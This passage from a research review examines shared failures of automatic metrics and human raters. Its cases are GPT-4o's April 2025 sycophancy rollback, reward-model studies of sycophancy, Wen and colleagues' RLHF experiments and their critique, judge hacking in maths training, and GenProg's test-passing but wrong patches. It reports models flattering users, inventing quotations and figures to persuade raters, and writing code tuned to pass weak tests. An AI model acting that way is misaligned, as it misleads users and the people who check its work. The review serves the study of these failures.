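This looks like another case of people and automatic judges rewarding the same surface quality, but the study is too small to establish that. It had 60 rated answers from 22 cases, and probably a dozen or so of the predictions were wrong. Even if the 60 ratings were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.3. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, and the students agreed on exact scores little more often than chance would predict, both of which would weaken any correlation. The LLM judges ranked the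 prompts in the same order as the students but agreed only weakly with them on individual cases (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33).

The students also did not simply reward length. In a case about a Turkish prison that withheld printouts sent to an inmate, the model analysed at length whether withholding them was lawful but reached a vague conclusion, and the students gave that step a low score. The court had accepted that it was lawful partly because neither side disputed it, a fact that was unavailable to the model. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of legal reasoning, not that the students were fooled.

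The last step of the expert's prompt, as the paper prints it, is backwards. It tells the model to predict a violation if the restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society, and no violation if it wasn't. If the model received that text, it could not have reasoned correctly, followed the instruction and predicted the correct ruling all at once.

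## Question answering: the GPT-4o update that agreed too much

A chatbot can also earn approval without giving a good answer by agreeing with the user. It can call a weak business plan brilliant, or side with a user who started the argument they are describing. Researchers call this sycophancy. Users are often right, so agreement counts as sycophancy only when the chatbot should have corrected them or at least expressed doubt.

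In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people heavily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and the tests before launch.

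### A new reward from thumbs up and thumbs down

When OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users leave on ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

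The invented scores below show how that could happen. The two answers keep the same scores throughout, and only the weights change.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, weighted 90/10 | Total, weighted 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights it used. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the company trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that GPT-4o learned to exploit that model. He also wonders who clicks thumbs up, since people mostly click thumbs down out of frustration.

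Two New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), staff found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI is more cautious and attributes the problem to several changes. Nobody has published a test that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed.

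### Four kinds of review and a decision to launch

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. The last was an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
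| Expert testing | Long conversations between staff and the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published model guidelines already discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

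ROUGE and BLEU compare a model's output with a reference, but the automatic signals that related to this model's manner did not. Questions such as "Should I quit my job?" have no reference answer. The maths and coding tests presumably had known answers, but a model that solves the problem and then praises the user still gets full marks.

The two accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Perhaps that discussion never became part of the formal review.

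The test results were good, but OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

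That version, from late March, had a milder form of the same problem. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

### Testing the model on what it had learned to earn

The offline evaluations and the A/B test both favoured the launch, but they failed in different ways. Users in the A/B test probably rewarded the flattery, while the offline evaluations, as far as OpenAI's account shows, didn't measure it.

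The automatic signal that did reward agreeing with users was based on thumbs clicks. Its match with the A/B test meant very little, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs up and then counted thumbs up to find out whether users liked it. If clicks favour flattery, they skew both the training and the test.

This is a less clear case of shared failure than that of the imitation models, because some people noticed the problem before launch, but OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than the quantitative results. Users may also have had good reasons to prefer the update. Lambert asks whether it might have been a far better assistant for most requests and failed only in personal reflection and debate. OpenAI hasn't published its A/B results, so readers can't use them to judge how much of the preference came from flattery.

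### Persuasive answers that confirm a misconception

A 2023 experiment at Anthropic offers a cleaner test, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that all rocks are solid. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of answer:

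- **A bare correction**, such as "I don't think that's right."
- **A helpful correction**, which explained why the user was wrong.
- **A sycophantic answer**, which argued that the user was right. To make it persuasive, they asked a model for subtle deception, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The helpful correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

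Five crowd workers also compared the sycophantic answer with the helpful correction for each misconception, making 1,330 comparisons. They weren't allowed to look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Both the reward model and the crowd workers were therefore less reliable on the questions where people most need help.

The 95% figure is weak evidence about agreement, because the bare correction was one sentence with no explanation and would probably lose to almost any full paragraph. The 45% figure is more informative, though some of the hardest "misconceptions" are not clearly false, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The paper acknowledges that some items may be factual. The sycophantic answers were also selected far more carefully than an ordinary chatbot's, so the experiment shows how well a very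 persuasive wrong answer can do but doesn't measure how often people encounter one.

The reward model's preference also affected which answers were selected. Sharma and colleagues asked a model for 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception, a few of which refuted it anyway, and used the reward model to pick the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect selector. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

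Ordinary preference data favoured agreement less strongly. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated how each feature affected which answer crowd workers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

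### Satisfied users and paid raters

In the GPT-4o case, ChatGPT's users were judging answers about their own plans, work and quarrels, and they had a stake in hearing that they were right. The crowd workers in the misconception experiment were judging an answer given to somebody else. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

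Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured users' satisfaction more directly. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

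In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right (by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second) and less willing to make amends (by 28% and 10%). Reddit's verdict is a rough outside check on the first experiment. In the second, nobody had judged the conflicts independently, so some participants may have deserved the support.

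Large collections of human preferences suggest that how much people favor agreement depends on who is judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The margins below are the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

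| Dataset and judges | All claims | Low stakes | High stakes | User wrong about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers playing the user | 10.6 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, real users | 8.6 | 7.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. But Arena voters favoured it much more when the stakes were high or when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Crowd workers playing the user showed no such pattern. This fits Schulman's suggestion, although the datasets also differ in topics and in the models compared.

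### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing. By August, it said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

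The same post treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits may be a poor check on sycophancy. Four employees told the Times that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI later withdrew. Participants in Cheng's experiments were also more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

When training GPT-5, released that month, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The card doesn't specify whether OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, which would make the offline result less impressive. In October,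 OpenAI added more evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, and described them in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a company memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Changing how developers use feedback may also leave much of the problem in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers. These were small models trained on public datasets, so the study doesn't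 show how much a strong reward from live clicks can add. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a reward model learns a bias from people's comparisons and how training with that model then amplifies it.

### Sycophancy in 2025 and 2026 models

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, on average, told posters they weren't at fault in 51% of disputes where Reddit had judged that they were. The following year, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages and counted how often each failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

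Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message made all 14 models more sycophantic. The rate rose by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and also found the largest increases with memory profiles. OpenAI had reported in its account of the April update that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

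Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion changes the measured rate considerably, and that researchers often use automatic judges without checking them against people's perceptions. The grader used by Bhattacharjee's group, however, agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

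An automatic judge's instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with judges that followed such rules. It failed to challenge 39.9% of the claims that needed correcting, compared with 36.9% after training with rules that favoured the opposite qualities. They had picked the 20 qualities because they expected this effect, and 20 random ones gave mixed results. Still, a developer who replaces users' clicks with a judge told to value supportiveness may reward the same flattery.

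## Question answering and code: training against a stand-in for hurried raters

OpenAI has not published how many of the answers that GPT-4o's users liked were wrong. To measure this kind of error, Wen and colleagues trained small models with rewards that imitated human raters, then had people judge the outputs on tasks with known answers. After training, people accepted wrong outputs much more often, although the models were hardly more accurate. This is probably the most direct evidence so far that automatic metrics and human raters can be fooled by the same shortcut, but other researchers have since found serious faults in the question-answering half of the experiment.

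### Three scores for each output

The experiment scores each output on the three things that Wen's group distinguishes in RLHF.

| Score | Reading questions (QuALITY) | Programs (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | Matches the answer of people with no time limit | Passes every test, 34 on average |
| Human approval | A rater's verdict within 3 minutes | A rater's verdict within 10 minutes |
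| Training reward | A reward model's score | Passes the two simplest tests |

The training reward stands in for the raters' judgment, and a model trained on it can learn to exploit its flaws. If the raters' judgment has the same flaws, what the model learned may also mislead the raters.

A shortcut that fools an automatic metric doesn't always fool people. The summarizer that Paulus's group trained on ROUGE exploited its reward, but readers could see that its summaries were broken. Wen's models were trained without feedback from the raters who later judged them, so any trick that worked on those raters had to carry over from the stand-in. Wen's group calls this misleading behavior "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because they never told the models to do it.

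### The raters and their tasks

Each question in QuALITY is about a long passage and originally had four possible answers. Wen's group kept the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it. Raters got the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and decided which answer was right.

The 35 raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had started with 45 and dismissed those who did badly in training, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to be careful.

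Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They all knew Python and could write and run their own tests. Both groups rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The models that answered the questions and wrote the programs each had about 7 billion parameters and had first been trained to imitate good examples.

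### A reward made of the two simplest tests

For code, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs, so the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in APPS and 0 if it didn't. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the starting model passed.

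Suppose the starting model writes 20 programs for a problem, of which 2 are correct. 15 of the programs pass the easiest test and 14 pass the next easiest. At least 9 programs must then pass both, so at least 7 wrong programs earn the full reward. Correct programs always earn it too, because they pass every test. The rule can therefore err only by rewarding wrong programs, and it uses the tests least likely to reject them.

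The score from the two simplest tests nevertheless imitated the raters well. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters. The full test suite, which defined true correctness, correlated with the raters at only 0.49 because it catches errors that they miss. A developer who used meta-evaluation to choose between the two automatic scores would therefore have picked the two simplest tests and discarded the better measure.

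### What training did to approval and correctness

Each group of raters judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups.

| Setup | Change in approval (points) | Rater error rate | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
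| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False approval, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points in the three setups. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. In the first setup, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, even though they could read the passage.

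Chance is unlikely to explain increases this large. The false approval rates are probably based on about 100 wrong outputs per model, which would give each rate a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The error rate also rose for 71% and 76% of individual raters on QuALITY and for 90% on APPS. The code result has the weakest statistical support because it depends on ten people (p = 0.049).

The raters put in at least as much effort on the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the QuALITY model. Raters of the programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

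As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less than it had with the stand-ins. Raters of programs became more confident, and their confidence better matched how often they were right. On QuALITY, raters more often said they were unsure, because this training did not reward the model for writing convincing arguments.

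### A wrong program that passed every test the rater wrote

In one APPS problem, people queue at a cinema to buy 25-ruble tickets, each holding a 25-, 50- or 100-ruble bill. The clerk starts with no money and must serve them in order. The program must print YES if the clerk can give everyone the right change and NO otherwise.

A simple solution tracks how many 25s and 50s the clerk has. A customer who pays with a 50 needs a 25 back, and one who pays with a 100 needs either a 50 and a 25 or three 25s. The trained model's program instead kept a single count and checked which bills the previous one or two customers had used. In a queue of three or four people, those customers supply most of the clerk's change, so the program can easily give the right answer. But the queue can have up to 100,000 people, and in a long queue the clerk's change depends on everyone who came before.

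The rater wrote five tests. The program passed all of them, and the rater accepted it.

The starting model's program was also wrong and also relied on the last two customers. The rater rejected it after noticing a line of code that looked two places back in the queue and seemed likely to crash when nobody was there. In Python, that line would actually read a bill from the other end of the queue, which is also a bug. The trained model's program first checked that an earlier customer existed, which removed the visible warning sign but didn't fix the method.

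In three other examples, Wen and colleagues report how much of the APPS test suite the programs passed:

| Rater's own tests, trained model | APPS tests passed, trained model | APPS tests passed, starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all 4 | 26.8% | 0% |
| Passed all 3 | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Passed all 3 | 32.6% | 58.1% |

In the first example, the rater was 100% confident that the program was correct. In the third, the trained model's program was worse than the starting model's, but its loops and conditions were so tangled that the rater gave up on following it and relied on tests. The starting model's program was clearly structured, and the rater found the missing condition just by reading it.

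The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common the pattern was. But across the wrong programs, training reduced the number of helper functions (short, named pieces of code that make a program easier to read) and made the logic more complex. Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test a rater wrote.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

On QuALITY, the trained model defended its choices better. The starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which raters noticed. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout and gave evidence, some of it invented.

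One question asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both models wrongly chose the answer that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave vague reasoning. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from studies, with figures such as a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. The rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if the figures had been real, a gain for the economy wouldn't mean more money for publishers.

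This resembles the confident errors that crowd workers missed in Hosking and colleagues' study, but here the raters could have searched the passage for the quotation. Three minutes probably left little time for that.

The researchers also tested whether a program could detect the problem from the model's internal activations. Their detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on the model trained with the two simplest tests.

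### A reward model that never received the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on the QuALITY experiment. They reran the training with the general reward model and saw the same pattern: reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model answered B 88.5% of the time. This made them suspicious, so they checked the code and found two problems.

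The first was that neither reward model received the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model answering the questions, so readers were unlikely to take the omission as a disclosure that the reward model lacked the story.

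The second was that the answering model got only the beginning of the story. The code cut stories to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't in about 86 to 88% of cases. It will have misjudged some, but probably too few to matter.

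These two problems change what the flat accuracy means. The model was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after, and guessing between two answers gives 50%, so it was writing arguments for answers that were mostly guesses. Training could improve those arguments but do little to make the answers more accurate. The raters had the whole story, so the stand-in lacked information that even a hurried person could use.

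### The corrected run

The critics then gave both models the full story. Llama 2, the original model, can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

This is strong evidence that a model with access to the story can learn to answer the questions, even when its reward comes from a general preference model, but weaker evidence about which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortening the stories and withholding them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall, so by their definition (reward up, accuracy down) the exploitation of the reward had disappeared even without the full stories. In their summary, they attribute the exploitation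 entirely to the missing and shortened stories, which doesn't fit this result. The switch to Llama 3.1 or the new prompts must have contributed.

Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. In Wen's human study, accuracy stayed flat but people approved more wrong outputs, so a run with flat accuracy and a rising reward could still mislead people.

The new prompts also describe an automatic check that labels each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it appears in the story. If the corrected run included this check, it may have helped by giving the reward model an easy way to penalize invented quotations, one of the trained model's main tricks.

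More importantly, the critics didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody knows whether people would accept them more often than before training. False approval can rise even while accuracy improves. The critics argue that a model probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

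They also left out the task-specific reward model, which was also missing the story. Each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days, and they had a limited academic budget.

### The reply from Wen's group

Wen's group told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that a person with three minutes can't check a long article, and that a reward model without access to the article simulates that limit. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier study, whose ratings Wen's group used, hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, such as debates between opposing sides and a tool for verifying quotations.

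The group also pointed out that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree but still called the behaviour unintended, because they hadn't prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people.

The reply is fair about intention, since training on a flawed reward isn't the same as asking for deception, and ROUGE is a flawed reward too. It is less convincing about realism. A hurried rater can still skim the passage or look for a quotation, while the reward model could do neither. Cutting the answering model's copy of the story doesn't simulate any limit on raters and just makes the right answer harder to find. A reader would not have expected either restriction from the original paper's description of its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline".

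The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that models trained on user feedback have already done this in released products, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. But they argue that the QuALITY numbers are weak evidence of how often ordinary training on raters' judgments leads models to mislead people.

### How much of the code result survives

Chandna and colleagues found truncation in the code experiment too. The training software cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which truncated roughly a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. A model that can't read the whole problem will write more wrong programs, and a tight length limit might encourage dense code that is hard to read. But they didn't rerun the training. They only checked the starting model's accuracy, which was about 35%, similar to the original figure. They would be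 somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the code result.

The length limit could explain the missing helper functions, but the main finding has a simpler explanation. The model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and the raters checked its programs with a few simple tests of their own, so programs written to pass the first kind also passed the second. The control fits this explanation, since training on the full test suite, presumably with the same length limits, raised correctness and left raters better calibrated.

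The APPS experiment does reasonably well on all five questions for identifying a shared failure. The shortcut was to write code that handled simple inputs correctly. Both the reward and the raters accepted this code, and the full test suite exposed its errors. Truncation could still explain part of the result. Because the researchers built the reward to resemble the raters, the experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does. A developer with all 34 tests would normally train on all of them, so the experiment is closer to the situation of a developer who has only a few weak tests, a common problem in automatic software repair.

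The QuALITY experiment's raters did accept more wrong answers, and the critique doesn't change that. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training can make a model better at persuading people when the model can't find the right answer and its reward can't check one. It doesn't show that the same thing happens when the model and the reward both have the necessary information.

### Later experiments with automatic judges

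No one seems to have published a replication with human raters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still described Wen's paper in November 2026 as the closest earlier result to its own. Most of the newer evidence covers only automatic judges, but these judges received the whole problem, which addresses one of the critics' main objections.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The reward was the verdict of an LLM judge, which read each problem and solution but had no reference answer. The table shows results for four of the twelve combinations on 200 problems that weren't used in training.

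| Model | Judge | Correct answers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

In one solution that the strongest judge accepted, three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step was right until the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Most people would catch the error if they did the sum, but someone who skimmed the neat working might not.

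Rewarding the larger model for correct answers, with otherwise identical training, raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The training method could therefore improve this model, and its accuracy stayed flat under the judges because of their verdicts. Rewarding the smaller model for correct answers produced no detectable gain, so its flat results under the judges are harder to interpret.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem with much stronger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the known answers instead brought accuracy to about 77%. A developer without known answers would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop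 training.

Given these two studies, a model probably doesn't need a missing story to exploit an automatic judge. They don't test whether the resulting answers would also fool people, which was the more unusual part of Wen's experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, but in the Marketplace benchmark the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study measured misleading language but not whether raters mistook wrong answers for right ones.

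One result for code points the other way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming problems, using either ordinary tests that let some wrong programs through or a stricter set. After 400 training steps, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Ordinary gaps in a test suite may therefore do little damage to small models over a short training run. Wen's reward was much easier to exploit because it used only the two tests per problem that wrong programs were most likely to pass.

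## Code: patches that pass the tests and look acceptable

Researchers in automatic program repair struggled with weak tests long before language models wrote code. GenProg, an early repair system, starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the bug causes to fail. It deletes lines or copies in lines from elsewhere in the program, favouring versions that pass more tests, until one version passes them all. Programmers call such a change a patch. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs, at about $8 each.

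### A human study of GenProg's patches

A second favourable result came the same year, in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*. Fry, Landau and Weimer tested whether patches from GenProg, which Weimer had helped to develop, made code harder to work with. They recruited 157 people, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and analysed the answers of the 102 who were accurate enough. Each participant read 23 excerpts of code, each 50 lines long, and answered a question about each one, such as what value a variable would have on a certain line.

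The excerpts came from 32 bugs and 40 distinct patches. Some showed the original buggy code, some a human patch, some GenProg's patch, and some GenProg's patch with an automatically generated comment describing what the change did.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of patch, but speed did. Participants took 20.9% longer to answer correctly about human patches that had lasted than about the buggy code. For GenProg's patches with comments, they took 10.6% less time than for the buggy code. Without the comments, GenProg's patches were slightly less maintainable than human ones. The comments may have revealed some of the answers, since they described how a patch changed values and conditions, which many of the questions were about.

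In one troubling example from the paper, a function in the programming language PHP that compares two strings had a bug that could make "abc" and "abcde" count as equal. A human programmer fixed it by deleting three lines that cut the comparison short. GenProg instead changed a different function, which trims characters such as spaces from the ends of strings, so that it always shortened a string by one character, however many spaces the string ended with.

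Fry and colleagues call the two patches functionally equivalent because both passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others. But a function that always removes exactly one character can't be trimming strings properly. Compared with the original code, participants were still 6.05% more accurate about GenProg's version, with its comment, and 0.25% less accurate about the human version.

### Most of the patches were wrong

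Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches that GenProg and two similar systems had produced. GenProg's developers had published 414 patches, often several for one bug, and 304 of them gave wrong output on the tests they had supposedly passed.

The tests were flawed in how they reported success. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, and ignored the image it produced. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could break the script meant to catch it. This may be how the broken trimming function passed thousands of tests.

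The table counts bugs, not patches. Kali is a system that Qi's group built for comparison.

| System | Reported as fixed | At least one patch really passes the tests | At least one patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass, 104 amounted to a single deletion or a command that made the program leave a piece of code early. This works when one test triggers a bug in some feature and no other test uses that feature, because removing the feature makes the failing test pass. One such patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. Others removed a safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code.

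Kali can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early. It still did at least as well as the three older systems, so their more elaborate searches added little.

Qi and colleagues' verdicts are a strong outside check because they had a test that exposed the error in each wrong patch, and they also compared patches with the developers' own fixes. When they reran GenProg with these tests included, it found new patches for two bugs, which were also wrong. After they added tests for those, it found no patches at all, correct or wrong. The list of 105 bugs was also flawed, since 36 were deliberate changes to how a program worked.

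### Did the two studies cover the same patches?

The two studies overlapped because Fry's group took its machine patches from GenProg's published results, one for each of 18 bugs: eight in PHP, seven in libtiff, and one each in gzip, Python and the web server lighttpd. Qi's group found correct GenProg patches for only two bugs, one in PHP and one in Python. At least 16 of the 18 machine patches in the human study were therefore wrong.

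However, Fry's group measured maintainability, not correctness. The researchers did not ask participants whether a patch fixed the bug. They showed them only 50 lines of code and told them not to run it. Qi and colleagues remark that there is no sign that any participant noticed the errors, but participants had little reason to look for them. This is at most a partial shared failure, because the faulty patches passed the tests, but the participants' favourable ratings were for maintainability.

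It is also doubtful that the same shortcut produced both results. Qi's group suggests that the patches seemed maintainable because most just removed code, and less code is easier to understand. But GenProg's patches without comments removed the same code and did slightly worse than human patches, so the comments probably mattered more.

The human study does give reason for caution about judging code by its appearance. Participants' ratings of how maintainable the code was had a correlation of only 0.13 with how accurately they answered questions about it. The correlation between their confidence in an answer and its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.18. When asked what makes code maintainable, they most often mentioned descriptive variable names, which did not predict accuracy.

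### Poor patches and held-out tests

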